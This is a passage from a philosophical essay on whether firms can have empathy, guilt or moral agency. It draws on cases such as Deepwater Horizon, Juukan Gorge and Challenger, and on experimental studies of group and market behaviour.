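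In a separate argument, Levy suspects that psychopaths who can barely imagine their own past or future don't grasp what it is for a victim to have a life with plans. He quotes one who felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug. Levy admits that this would not excuse psychopaths who plan ahead successfully. That limit matters when comparing firms with psychopaths, because large firms often plan years ahead.

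An obvious reply is that callous disregard for victims is exactly what we blame people for. Levy answers that the disregard is worse in someone who understands what he is disregarding. That seems right, but psychopaths may understand more than this suggests. An armed robber who relies on people's fear to get their money can't be wholly ignorant of that fear, though he may not see it as a reason not to rob them. Levy's argument therefore supports blaming psychopaths less better than it supports not blaming them at all. Marshall and colleagues note that American courts normally hold psychopaths responsible.

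Kennett's view also supports blaming psychopaths less, but for a different reason: people who can't keep their aims consistent have less control over what they do. The disagreement matters most for an agent who is cold but consistent, like Kant's man on a day when he decides to ignore his duty. His coldness may partly excuse him if Levy and Haji are right, but he has no such excuse if Kennett is right that the deeper failure is one of reason, because nothing is wrong with his reasoning.

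### Where concern comes from

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that affective empathy is a poor moral guide even for people who have plenty of it. He compares it to a spotlight because it makes us care about whoever we are looking at, and we tend to look at people who are nearby, attractive or similar to us. He discusses an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues in which people heard an interview with a gravely ill ten-year-old called Sheri. They could then move her up a charity's waiting list, ahead of children who needed help more or had waited longer. About a third of those asked to stay objective moved her up, compared with about three-quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt.

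Bloom prefers what he calls rational compassion, which means wanting other people to do well and thinking carefully about how to help them. But wanting people to do well for their own sake is concern, so his argument counts against affective empathy but doesn't show that morality is possible without concern. Someone who leaves Sheri where she is on the list may care a great deal about the children ahead of her without ever having heard their voices.

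That concern still has to come from somewhere. Careful thought isn't an obvious source, because a person can calculate how many children a policy will save without caring whether it saves any. Consistency isn't an obvious source either, because a man who cares only about his own pain isn't contradicting himself, just as Joe, the imaginary Apple employee, doesn't contradict himself by wanting money for himself and not for Apple.

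One answer comes from Blair's theory that concern for others begins when a child is upset by someone else's crying. If so, people may need affective empathy to acquire concern but not to keep it. Priya may have learned to care about other people's pain as a child because it upset her, and may still care after giving ten thousand injections, even though it no longer upsets her.

### Keeping a promise, understanding it and answering for it

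The fourth premise is false if it means that only an agent with affective empathy can keep a commitment. Priya can keep her promise to the boy while feeling nothing for him. But she must be consistent enough to act on the promise when the time comes, and she needs a reason to keep it that still moves her when she is busy and nobody would find out. That reason could be concern for the boy or caring about keeping her word.

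Understanding a commitment takes more than being able to repeat it. Suppose a nurse has promised a patient numbing cream before an injection, and the clinic runs out. If she thinks the promise was about cream, she may decide that it no longer applies and go ahead, but if she realises it was about pain, she will look for some ice. Knowing what the cream was for takes cognitive empathy. If nobody is checking, she also has to care whether the injection hurts, though she needn't feel distress herself.

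The premise is most plausible as a claim about blame, though even then affective empathy is not quite the right requirement. It makes little sense to resent someone who can't see another person's suffering as any reason to stop, though it may be sensible to sue him or avoid him. A more defensible premise is that it makes sense to resent an agent for breaking an ethical commitment only if the agent can give weight to other people's welfare for its own sake. Humans may well acquire this capacity through affective empathy, but the research on psychopaths doesn't rule out other ways of acquiring it.

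## Can a firm have anything like empathy or guilt?

The best-known argument that firms have neither empathy nor guilt comes from the law professor Joel Bakan, in his book *The Corporation* (2004) and a documentary of the same name. As Björnsson and Hess summarise it, he argues that many existing corporations match the profile of a psychopath.

Calling a firm a psychopath is often a fair description of its behaviour, for example when it lies to its customers, injures some of them and shows no remorse. But two agents can behave alike for different reasons. A psychopath didn't choose his condition and can't easily change it, whereas a firm may hurt people because it pays bonuses for sales and none for safety, which its board could change at the next meeting. We can also infer little from the comparison about the people inside the firm, since kind people can work for a callous one. Schwenkenbecher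 notes that much of the management research on "corporate psychopathy" is about psychopathic managers, which is a different subject.

Calling a firm a psychopath may excuse it, though people who do so usually mean to condemn it. Levy and Haji think psychopaths deserve less blame, and Schwenkenbecher points out that if firms really were like psychopaths, they would stand outside ordinary morality. How much blame a callous firm deserves may therefore depend on whether it lacks the capacity for guilt and concern or has failed to develop and use it.

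### What guilt does

Björnsson and Hess argue that a firm can have a "moral equivalent" of guilt, though they don't claim that it feels anything. They take the same functionalist approach to guilt as to beliefs, and hold that a firm needs an equivalent only for the parts of guilt that moral agency requires. They use the term "moral equivalent" so that anyone who wishes can keep the word "guilt" for the feeling.

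Their example again involves Acme, the imaginary chemical maker, which now makes steel additives at a great profit. A competitor, B-Corp, accuses Acme of polluting the river beside its plant, and there is a public outcry. Acme's first investigation suggests the accusation may be true. The new production line uses the polluting chemicals, its design leaves out safety measures that would have protected the river, and records show it has been using more solvent than it should. The board votes unanimously that Acme is responsible.

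What Acme does next resembles what a guilty person does. Priya, the nurse who forgot her promise to numb a boy's arm, might react like this:

| Part of guilt | Priya | Acme |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that one is to blame | She thinks she was careless about the boy | The board adopts the position that Acme polluted the river |
| Anger at oneself | She reproaches herself | Acme reprimands the managers who designed the line |
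| Submitting to others | She lets his mother tell her off | Acme becomes almost obsequious about other environmental issues |
| Making amends | She stays with him through her lunch break | Acme gives money to environmental causes and starts the expensive work of assessing the damage |
| Changing one's ways | She puts the cream next to the needles | Acme hires a consultant to find and correct what went wrong |

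All this could happen even if nobody at Acme believed the company had done anything wrong. Employees can carry out a clean-up they think unnecessary, just as they can carry out a plan to make steel additives without caring about steel. Björnsson and Hess add that some of the change may come without anyone planning it. After the outcry, a few employees handle solvents more carefully, their colleagues tolerate or encourage it, and eventually careful handling becomes the norm.

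But a cold and calculating person could do everything in the table to avoid a lawsuit. The philosopher Paul Russell, whom Björnsson and Hess quote, thinks that moral emotions, unlike calculation, motivate people independently of outside penalties and make moral considerations stand out from everything else competing for their attention. He compares someone without these emotions to a person who can't feel fear, who may know that a cliff is dangerous and still wander along its edge without paying attention.

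A firm would need its own ways to direct attention to moral problems and to motivate a response. For attention, Björnsson and Hess suggest using the promotions, penalties and policies that already keep employees focused on profit. Acme could also hire people who are good at spotting moral problems and give them authority. For motivation, it could have a standing commitment to compensate anyone it harms. This commitment would take effect when Acme found that it was responsible, rather than when somebody calculated that paying would be wise.

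### Telling guilt from a strategic apology

Acme's donations in the story were highly publicised, and it acted only after the outcry. A firm with no guilt and a good public relations department would have done the same.

Björnsson and Hess reply that a commitment can have a selfish origin without being selfish now. Acme may have adopted its policy of compensating people partly to protect its image, but people can later follow the policy without thinking about image. Similarly, human guilt may have evolved because it made our ancestors more attractive partners, but that isn't why Priya apologises to the boy.

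One way to tell guilt from strategy is to see which new facts would change the firm's behaviour. Björnsson and Hess quote a remark by the philosopher Stephen Darwall about indignation. Our indignation fades if we learn that a man couldn't have known what he was doing, but not if we learn that expressing it will only provoke him. Guilt should work in the same way. Suppose Acme did pollute the river, but the newspapers lose interest. Acme will continue the clean-up if it has something like guilt, and stop if its apology was strategic. Now suppose Acme turns out to be innocent, but the public will never believe it. A firm moved by guilt will withdraw its apology, whereas a strategic firm may go on apologising.

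In the story, Acme turns out to be innocent. Its consultants find that the pollution came from B-Corp's own plant, and that B-Corp probably accused Acme to avoid the blame. Acme takes back its apologies, publishes the findings and considers retaliation, which escalates as B-Corp denies everything. Björnsson and Hess offer this as an example of corporate indignation, but the example doesn't distinguish sincere firms from strategic ones, because both would be glad to clear their names.

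Another objection is that angry people often want a wrongdoer to suffer, and a firm can't. Björnsson and Hess answer that a firm with guilt will have a conflict between its new values and its old habits. This conflict is disruptive, the firm is motivated to end it, and they think it can satisfy an angry victim as well as pain can. That is hard to believe, because replacing its accounting software would disrupt Acme in a similar way, and this wouldn't satisfy the people who used to fish in the river. Their better answer is that an agent with the right motivation and attention is already a proper target of indignation, whether or not its guilt hurts.

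They argue that if a firm can have its own beliefs and goals, the same reasoning shows that it can have something equivalent to guilt. Readers who find corporate guilt absurd may prefer to deny that firms have beliefs as well. Those who accept corporate beliefs but not corporate guilt have to explain what is missing when a firm has a state that does everything guilt does.

### Zombie companies

Leffler argues in *Zombies Incorporated* that firms have no mental states because they can't experience anything. On this view, a mental state has to be something its owner could experience. A person may have an unconscious belief, but she could become conscious of it. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that works exactly like a person but feels nothing, and Leffler thinks firms are zombies in roughly this sense, since they only mimic agents that have mental states.

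Leffler supports this by comparing how we may treat firms and people. An adult citizen should be free to vote and join a political party, but a company shouldn't. Suppose also that a president has to settle a dispute over a 5% pay rise, and that winning would satisfy the workers' desires exactly as much as the companies', with no other important effects. It seems obvious that the president should side with the workers. And a government may close down or break up a coal company that pollutes too much and spreads misinformation about the climate, but it would be monstrous to kill or mutilate a person who did the same amount of damage.

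These judgments seem right, but they concern what people owe to firms, while whether Acme is responsible for the river depends on what firms owe to people. Björnsson and Hess deny that accepting firms as moral agents commits them to giving weight to firms' interests, and Leffler says that the argument leaves firms' status as moral agents mostly unaffected. Acme's lack of feeling explains why closing it wouldn't be cruel to it, but doesn't show that it can't be responsible.

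Leffler doubts that existing firms always have the abilities that moral agency requires. Where they don't, we may blame them anyway as a kind of bluff. Parents scold a small child for eating a sweet that he couldn't resist, because the scolding may improve his behaviour later. Similarly, enough public anger might give a firm's managers a reason to set up an office that examines its past misconduct.

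The bluff may work, but it is doubtful that it counts as blame. In *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm discuss Darwall's argument that usefulness is the wrong kind of reason for resentment. Someone can act resentful because it will do some good, but she can't come to resent a person just by noticing that resentment would be useful, any more than she can come to believe in God just by noticing that belief would be comforting. So even if the bluff worked, that wouldn't show that the firm deserved blame.

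Philosophers disagree about whether firms can feel anything. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if consciousness depends on how matter is organised, then some large groups of people are probably conscious. Leffler thinks a theory that implies this is more likely to be wrong than common sense is. Christian List and the philosopher Bryce Huebner think a group could be conscious in principle, but that existing groups probably aren't because their members aren't connected closely enough. Björnsson and Hess designed their case so that it doesn't depend on whether firms are conscious.

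### Anger at BP

In *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, Shoemaker (2019) challenges corporate guilt more directly by asking what people want when they are angry. The paper begins with the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010, after which eleven workers were presumed dead and nearly five million barrels of oil leaked into the Gulf of Mexico. Shoemaker lived in New Orleans, where everyone was angry with BP but had trouble finding anything to be angry *at*. Many people boycotted BP petrol stations, but BP had sold them years earlier, so the boycott hurt independent owners.

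Shoemaker works out what angry people want by looking at what leads them to forgive. Suppose a friend promised to help you move house and didn't turn up. You might forgive him if he admits his fault, apologises or makes it up to you. But psychological research suggests that sincere remorse matters most. If you learned that he was only pretending to be sorry, you would probably take back your forgiveness. On Shoemaker's account, remorse means seeing what you did from your victim's point of view and being pained by it, which requires affective empathy.

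This gives Shoemaker an answer to Björnsson and Hess, who treat the feeling of guilt as useful because it directs attention and motivates people to make amends. On their view, a firm can find other ways to do both. Shoemaker says that remorse is valuable apart from its uses. The victim wants the wrongdoer to see what he did to her, and a firm that makes every appropriate change still hasn't seen what it did to her.

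He concludes that firms are answerable but not accountable. An agent is answerable if it can weigh reasons, so that it makes sense to ask "Why did you do that?" It is accountable if it can also regard other people with empathy. We can protest against BP's decisions and demand different ones, but it makes no sense to direct at BP the kind of anger that only remorse can satisfy. By these definitions, psychopaths may be neither answerable nor accountable, because their judgement is impaired as well as their empathy. If so, Bakan's comparison of firms to psychopaths is slightly unfair to firms, because firms can weigh reasons.

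Shoemaker prints an objection that Björnsson sent him. Björnsson imagines that BP writes to its victims and clearly understands why they are outraged. It has independent experts investigating what happened, is doing all it reasonably can to repair the damage, and meets regularly to discuss what it should have done differently, and none of this is strategic. Björnsson finds it hard to see what more a victim could reasonably ask for. Shoemaker replies that these are only decisions and actions, and that if he later wondered whether BP had been sincere, he would have nothing more to find out.

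But people could still find evidence about whether respect for the victims guided what BP did, as Rozeboom's account of sincerity requires. The minutes of a meeting might show that lawyers had suggested the letter to reduce the damages, or that the board had approved extra repairs after learning that it had no legal duty to pay for them. The only thing nobody could find is a moment when BP felt its victims' pain, which some victims will want. This is a reason to think that forgiving a firm will never be quite like forgiving a friend, but a weaker reason to think that the firm isn't responsible.

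Shoemaker concedes that what we want may be sincerity, and that remorse may only be the human way to signal it. In that case, a firm could become accountable to some degree by installing an automatic response to its own wrongdoing, which would have to cost it a lot in the short term and operate whatever the effect on profits. He thinks no firm does enough at present. This concession changes his account of what firms lack, from a feeling they could never have to an arrangement they haven't made.

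The legal scholar Amy Sepinwall takes a stricter view. According to Shoemaker, she argued in 2017 that genuine moral responsibility requires the feeling of guilt, which firms lack. Shoemaker himself grants firms an equivalent of guilt and denies them only remorse. Sepinwall's view has some force, because if a man says he is guilty of something terrible but feels nothing, we suspect that he hasn't understood what he did. But we suspect this because a human being who feels nothing usually doesn't care and won't change. Björnsson and Hess can ask whether the suspicion would be justified in the case of an agent that reliably did change, at its own expense.

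### An apology to a prisoner of war

In 1944 and 1945, Mitsubishi forced James Murphy, an American prisoner of war, to work in a copper mine, where the prisoners had two hours of heating a day and many died of pneumonia. In 2009, Japan's ambassador to the United States apologised in general terms to the many people who had suffered in the war. LeBar describes how Murphy and several other former prisoners turned their backs and left the room. Six years later, seven Mitsubishi executives met Murphy privately in Los Angeles. They apologised for depriving the prisoners of food, water, medical treatment and sanitation, then bowed. One of them, Hikari Kimura, said he felt "a pained sense of ethical responsibility as a fellow human being". Murphy was almost embarrassed, because he hadn't expected so much feeling.

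LeBar uses the meeting to show a tension between two popular views. One is that a firm is a full member of the moral community in its own right. The other is that members of this community must be able to exchange reactive attitudes, and so to resent, apologise and forgive. Feeling seems to have made the difference to Murphy, but the feeling belonged to the executives, and Kimura had spoken as a human being. LeBar finds no good model of how an executive's feelings could count as the firm's, and says he has no complete solution.

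The executives who bowed in 2015 presumably had nothing to do with running the mine in 1944. A bow from seven sympathetic strangers would have meant much less to Murphy, because the apology had to come from Mitsubishi. A form letter from Mitsubishi would also have meant much less. The apology seems to have needed both the firm's responsibility and the executives' feeling. A firm may therefore be able to take part in an apology without having feelings itself, provided it can authorise people who do have them to speak for it.

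This leaves open how sincere Mitsubishi was. The company kept the press out of the room, which counts against the idea that it was only after publicity. But it also refused to apologise unless it could be sure beforehand that Murphy would accept.

### Feelings that employees share

Kuipers suggested that a firm could rely on its people for a moral sense, as it relies on them for imagination. Michael Brady, a philosopher whose work Schwenkenbecher draws on, gives an account of group emotion that makes this more precise. He uses the example of London students who protested against higher tuition fees. In his view, they shared a group emotion because they all felt similar anger, knew that the others felt it, caught it from one another, and accepted it in one another. The group itself felt nothing beyond what the students felt. Such an emotion can still help a group think, because it makes people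 pay attention to something they might have ignored and reconsider it.

Schwenkenbecher applies this to a dispute at the University of Western Australia in 2015. The university had agreed to set up a research centre under the Danish economist Bjørn Lomborg. Many of its academics thought his work was too close to a controversial political agenda and that the centre would harm the university's reputation. They were so angry that the vice-chancellor withdrew the offer, saying that the university had not predicted the scale of the reaction.

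The anger changed the university's decision, but it was directed at the university's leaders, who presumably didn't share it. They might have given way for the same reason a shop gives way to a boycott. An emotion shared by employees isn't yet the firm's own concern, and it becomes part of how the firm decides only if the decision-makers have to take it seriously as a moral objection.

Schwenkenbecher accepts that outrage on this scale is rare and unreliable, and that misinformed crowds can be outraged by good decisions. Her main, more modest claim is that a firm can benefit from moral emotions even if it has none of its own, because the people who make its decisions have them. (She makes an exception for groups that consist of psychopaths or give too much weight to a psychopath's judgement.) This shows that the emotions are available, but Acme's directors could still disregard theirs when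 they vote. Only studies of real groups can settle how much members' emotions affect the group's decisions.

The philosopher Stephanie Collins holds that a firm can have moral emotions through its members. Leffler replies that if a firm could feel humiliation or guilt in this way, we should worry about punishing it too harshly, but we don't. This reply isn't conclusive, because we do worry about ordinary employees when a court imposes a ruinous fine, though for their own sake and not because the firm is suffering.

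### Recognising that someone has a claim

Morrison and colleagues start instead with the emotions people have towards firms, and ask what a firm would have to be like for those emotions to make sense.

In April 2017, a 69-year-old doctor, David Dao, was badly hurt when officers dragged him off a United Airlines flight. United at first tried to blame Dao. On 10 April, Twitter users mentioned the airline 1.2 million times, eleven times as often as on the day two weeks earlier when it had stopped two girls from boarding in leggings. Morrison and colleagues are most struck by the outrage at United's attempt to shift the blame. People were addressing United and expecting a proper answer, as well as registering that something bad had happened to Dao.

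This leads to three conditions for being a moral agent. The first two are that people can have reactive attitudes towards the agent and can start a dialogue with it by expressing them. A man whose house has been destroyed may shout at the hurricane, but he can't start a conversation with it. These two conditions aren't enough, because a psychopath can meet both and discuss his victim's complaint intelligently without being moved by it. The third condition is that the agent recognises other people's authority to make claims on it.

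Suppose a woman who fishes downstream from Acme writes to the company that its solvents are killing the fish. Acme might pass her letter to a department that estimates how much bad publicity she could cause. She has no lawyer and few friends, so nobody replies. Acme has treated her letter as information about a risk. But Acme might instead have a rule that anyone who says the plant has harmed them is owed an investigation and an answer, and that a manager has to stop the discharge if the complaint is correct. Acme would then be treating her as someone with a right to object, which it could do without feeling anything.

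Morrison and colleagues set out the conditions without saying whether firms meet them. They regard it as a separate question whether an inability to feel emotions would exempt a firm from blame, as severe cognitive impairment exempts a person. Nobody can find out what it is like to be Acme, but outsiders can often find out what happens to a complaint, so their account makes the practical question easier to investigate.

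The fifth premise of the argument about corporate promises, that a firm has no capacity for empathy, is very probably true if it means affective empathy. But the better version of the fourth premise required only the ability to give weight to other people's welfare for its own sake. Björnsson and Hess break this kind of caring into three abilities: noticing what matters morally, responding to it non-strategically, and changing one's priorities after failing to respond. A firm can be organised to do all three. Someone might object that this isn't real concern because nobody feels it. Priya's concern for the children could outlast her feeling for them, but she is conscious and could feel for them again, so her example doesn't prove that a firm's concern is the same as hers.

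### Juukan Gorge

On 24 May 2020, the mining company Rio Tinto blew up two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia to expand an iron ore mine. People had used the shelters continuously for 46,000 years. The site is sacred to the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people, the traditional owners of the land. Rio Tinto had legal permission. After a public outcry and a parliamentary inquiry, it apologised without reservation, and its chief executive and several other senior executives stood down.

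Schwenkenbecher uses the inquiry's reports and the company's own documents to trace what Rio Tinto knew. When it applied for permission, nobody yet understood how important the shelters were. The permission required it to survey the site and remove any objects it could, and the survey in 2014 found that the shelters were of the highest archaeological significance in Australia. The finding didn't lead anyone to reconsider the plan. Once the objects had been removed, the company's systems showed the area as "cleared". The unit responsible for heritage and relations with the traditional owners had the full facts, but it had little connection with the people who planned and ran the mine, and no clear way to alert the executives in London. As managers came and went, those who remained lost track of what was there.

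The chief executive said that he didn't learn of the shelters' significance until the day of the explosion. The inquiry found this hard to believe, and said that if it was true, two of his senior colleagues had helped to keep him in "a state of deliberate ignorance". Schwenkenbecher finds it plausible that senior executives didn't know the details of one site, but says they should have.

Ignorance can't explain what Rio Tinto did in the last few days before the explosion. When the traditional owners learned that it was imminent, they asked the company to stop or at least delay it. The heritage unit then asked colleagues to stop loading explosives, but workers loaded more holes after that request arrived.

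Rio Tinto's conduct is poor evidence of anything like guilt. The company later investigated, apologised and lost some of its leaders, which is much of what Acme does in the story. But by then the public was furious and parliament was asking questions, so a strategic firm would have done the same. Before the explosion, when stopping would have cost money and the shelters weren't yet national news, the objection had no effect. The heritage unit's request also shows that it isn't enough for some employees to care, or at least to see that something is wrong, because the unit couldn't stop the work.

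Shoemaker's description of a firm as answerable fits Rio Tinto quite well. The inquiry could ask why the company had done it, and the company could give a detailed answer about missed opportunities and poor communication. But the traditional owners had told the inquiry about dealings in which they found Rio Tinto disrespectful, uncaring and even cruel. A list of faults in its procedures may not be the acknowledgement they wanted.

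The account based on authority best explains what went wrong. Rio Tinto recognised the state's authority, since it applied for permission and waited to get it. The traditional owners also made a demand, but nobody who could stop the explosion had to satisfy it first. A rule against blasting until such demands were resolved could have saved the shelters, and Rio Tinto could have followed it without having any feelings.

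Schwenkenbecher rejects the excuse that Rio Tinto was too disorganised to deserve full blame. One part of the company knew what another part was about to destroy, and the result was bad even for the company, which had to give up the planned expansion and restore the shelters as far as possible. Kennett describes psychopaths as similarly inconsistent and self-defeating, and thinks this reduces their responsibility. But Schwenkenbecher argues that Rio Tinto, unlike a psychopath, is to blame for its disorder, because it created the disorder and could have avoided it. The inquiry concluded that the company communicated poorly because it did not take Indigenous heritage seriously enough. If that is right, its ignorance was partly a result of what it valued.

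Her argument depends on Rio Tinto having been able to do better before the disaster, and the company's later conduct suggests that it could have. In August 2020, three months after the explosion, its board published a review that described the "blind spot" and how it had arisen. The board could have ordered a similar review in 2014, when the company received the survey. Unlike a psychopath, a company can investigate why it ignores other people and reorganise itself in response.

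## How much of the members' conscience reaches the firm's decisions

Before the explosion at Juukan Gorge, some of Rio Tinto's staff asked their colleagues to stop loading explosives, but the loading continued. Kuipers hoped that a firm could rely on its members' moral sense instead of having its own. A firm's inability to feel empathy would then matter less, because most of its employees can feel it. But their empathy protects outsiders only if it affects what the firm does, and several ordinary features of large organisations make that harder.

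### Divided work and official roles

People can't object to harm they don't know about, and a firm that divides up a job also divides up the knowledge of what the job does. Suppose a chemist at Acme, the imaginary chemical maker, chooses a new solvent. She knows that it poisons fish, but not that any of it escapes. The engineer who runs the plant knows that forty litres a week leak into the river, but he thinks it is harmless. The buyer knows only that it costs 30% less than the old one. Any of them would object to poisoning a river, and they might find out that they were doing it if they told each other what they knew.

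Acme could solve this by making somebody responsible for the whole picture, but another problem would remain. In *Morality and the Ideal of Rationality in Formal Organizations* (1970), the philosopher John Ladd argued that organisations exclude moral reasons even when their staff are well aware of them. Under the ideal of rationality he described, an official's decision is rational if it serves the organisation's goals. She makes it as the holder of a post, and it counts as the organisation's decision rather than hers, so her private reasons have no place in it. Ladd compared this to a game, whose rules settle what counts as a reason for a move. A chess player who spares his opponent's queen out of pity has simply made a bad move. Likewise, an official may consider honesty if lying would lead to lawsuits, but not simply because lying is wrong. Ladd concluded that parts of this ideal are incompatible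 with ordinary morality, and that having to live with both is one source of alienation in industrial society.

Something like this happened the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* took off in January 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching because cold weather might stop the rubber seals from working. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew to discuss it. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, the company recommended launching, and seven astronauts died. Lund knew the same facts about the seals in both roles, but as a manager he was supposed to weigh them differently.

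But Ladd was describing an ideal, and firms needn't follow it strictly. Acme counts environmental responsibility among its goals, so a director who brings up the river is acting within the firm's rules. Ladd could reply that Acme might drop this goal tomorrow, whereas a person can't excuse herself from honesty by deciding that it is no longer one of her aims. That would be a reason to doubt that Acme's commitment is moral, but while Acme has the goal, its directors' consciences can still influence its decisions.

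There is also a good reason to keep some private convictions out of official decisions. A bank clerk who disapproves of divorce shouldn't turn down loans to divorced people. Job roles protect the public from employees' moral views as well as from their greed. A firm therefore has to decide which moral objections count and who has to listen to them, rather than just telling everybody to follow their own conscience.

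### Groups against individuals

People who know the facts and feel free to raise a moral objection may still behave worse in a group than alone. Much of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two sides each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each side earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

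*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) combined 130 comparisons between individuals and groups in situations where the two sides had reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Groups were generally more competitive with other groups than individuals were with other individuals. The gap was larger when the members had to reach a joint decision, as a board does, than when each member chose separately. It was also larger when the conflict of interest was severe and when the players could communicate freely. It was smaller when the experimenters had the opponent answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. If firms behave the same way, a regular supplier who can retaliate has less to fear from a firm than someone who lives downstream of its factory and can't retaliate.

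*Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) reviews three possible explanations. Members of a group may encourage one another to be greedy. They may expect the other group to be greedy and defect to protect themselves. They may also feel safer making a selfish choice when outsiders can't tell who proposed it. One experiment in the review found that a single member who wanted to defect got the whole group to defect more than half the time, so two cooperative people in a group of three can't be confident of restraining the third. In another, groups proposed how to split a sum of money with a second party who could reject the offer, and the most competitive members had the most influence on what their group offered. Members' offers remained low when they later played alone.

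However, a group may defect because it has understood the game. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) concludes that groups are more likely than individuals to choose what standard game theory predicts. The theory usually assumes that players reason well and want money, so behaviour that fits it could reflect clearer thinking, greater selfishness or both. Groups also do better than individuals in some games where everyone gains by coordinating, which selfishness does not easily explain.

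The dictator game is a better test of selfishness because it involves almost no strategy. One side receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. Kugler and colleagues report that groups gave more than individuals did in one study and significantly less in another. The generous groups had two members, who talked face to face and came to the front of the room for their payment, while the selfish groups had three members, who communicated by computer. The studies differed in too many ways to know which difference mattered, but anonymity is a plausible explanation. If so, a board that records how each director voted might behave better than one that records only the result.

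Trust games also give mixed results. One side sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the other side decides how much to send back. Some researchers found that groups returned less than individuals. *Trust between individuals and groups* (Kugler, Bornstein and colleagues, 2007) found groups less trusting than individuals but just as trustworthy. So groups are usually more competitive than individuals, particularly against other groups, but they aren't necessarily more willing to cheat someone who trusts them.

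### Eight people and eight mice

Refusing to do something wrong can seem pointless if somebody else will do it anyway. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested how this affects people's choices. They told participants, most of them students, that they could save a healthy young mouse, which would live for about two years, or receive €10 and have it gassed. The participants also watched a video of mice dying. (These were surplus laboratory mice, which would all have died without the experiment, but participants learned this only afterwards.)

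In one condition, 124 people each chose alone between money and the life of one mouse. In the other, 128 people made the choice in groups of eight, with eight mice to a group. Each member who chose the money got €10, whatever the rest did, but if even one member chose it, all eight mice died, and this happened in every group. A significantly larger share of people chose the money in groups than alone, even though a deciding choice in a group killed eight mice instead of one.

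A decent person might take the money because refusing is unlikely to save anything. In an earlier mouse experiment by two of the same researchers, 46% of people who decided alone took the money. If the members of a group chose as those people did, the chance that all seven of your companions would refuse is 0.54 to the power of seven, or about 1.3%. You would therefore forgo €10 for that small a chance of saving anything. Even if only one person in ten were willing to kill, your refusal would make no difference more than half the time.

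The participants seem to have reasoned this way, since those who thought they were less likely to make a difference were more likely to kill. The researchers found the same pattern when people chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. People who made this choice twice in a group were more selfish the second time, but on average people who decided alone were not. When group members chose in turn, almost nobody gave up the money after learning that someone before them had taken it.

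These groups followed a rule that let any one member bring about the harm. If the mice died only when all eight members agreed, and people chose as they did when deciding alone, the chance of the mice dying would fall from over 99% to about 0.2%, with no change in anybody's character. The real figure would probably be higher, because each member could take the money and rely on somebody else to refuse. Still, the calculation suggests that it matters a great deal whether a firm's procedures let one person go ahead with an action or let one person stop it. Rio Tinto's heritage unit could only ask for a halt.

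Sharing the blame may also weaken the deterrent against wrongdoing. Keshmirian, Hemmatian and their co-authors (2022) found that people assign less punishment to someone who causes a death as part of a group than to someone who does it alone, because they think each member caused less of it. An employee who expects this has less to fear from other people's disapproval, which Kuipers regards as the main check on behaviour that the law doesn't cover.

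### Markets, or simply being asked ten times

A firm's staff also work in markets, and the earlier mouse experiment seemed to show that markets themselves weaken people's morals. *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) compared people who decided alone with pairs of buyers and sellers who bargained over how to split €20. If a pair agreed, a mouse died. Of the people who decided alone, 46% would let a mouse die for €10, while 72.2% of sellers would do so for €10 or less. With more traders, the price of a mouse's life fell much further.

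*Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (Breyer and Weimann, 2013) soon disputed this, arguing that the results should be interpreted in exactly the opposite way. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) raised a more informative objection, that the people deciding alone had chosen once, while the traders had played ten rounds. Its experiment varied the market and the number of rounds separately. Participants in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the researchers would not donate the 60 francs needed for a leprosy patient's operation in India. The table gives the share of people who, in at least one round, would give up the operation for 10 francs or less.

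| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repeating the original comparison, between one round without a market and ten rounds with one, gave almost the same result. But when the number of rounds was the same, bargaining made hardly any difference, so repetition explains nearly all of the gap.

Part of this comes from counting each person's worst round. Bartling and colleagues found that choices were fairly stable on average over the ten rounds, so people weren't steadily getting worse. But about 60% of those in the ten-round version without a market changed their price at least once. Judged by their least scrupulous round, 89.5% of these people would give up the operation for 10 francs or less, compared with 42.1% judged by their most scrupulous. When the researchers used each person's median price instead, the share for everyone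 in that version was 57.1%, still higher than the 41.2% among people who chose once. The researchers tentatively suggest that behaving well in one round may make people feel entitled to behave badly in another.

One bad decision can determine what a firm does, even after many good ones. A safety manager may refuse every month for nine months to approve a faulty valve but approve it in the tenth, and the factory then uses it for years.

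Competition may have some effect of its own. *Competition and moral behavior* (2023) tested this with 18,123 participants across 45 experimental designs, chosen at random from those submitted by invited research teams. Overall, competition made behaviour slightly less moral. But results varied so much between designs that no single experiment, including those with mice, is a reliable guide.

Groups of students in a laboratory also differ from firms. The groups in Kugler and colleagues' review usually have about three members, who are new to the task, have no boss and share the same financial interest. A firm's members have careers to protect, and their interests often conflict. A firm also has a reputation, which might make it more careful than a group of strangers, and it can write rules about what its staff may do. But the students could see exactly what harm they were causing, and nobody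 had selected them for their willingness to cause it. The experiments show that the way a group decides changes how ordinary people behave, but we can't tell from them how large the change is at an oil company.

### Promotion and distance

A firm's decisions depend mostly on people near the top, who may not be typical of its staff. Suppose that one in five of a firm's new salespeople will mislead a customer to make a sale, and that their higher sales make them twice as likely as the others to be promoted at each level. They will make up a third of the staff one level up, half two levels up and 80% four levels up. A bonus scheme that counts only sales would be enough to cause this, even if nobody preferred dishonest managers.

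 The figures are invented, and a firm that checked how its salespeople got their results could produce the opposite pattern.

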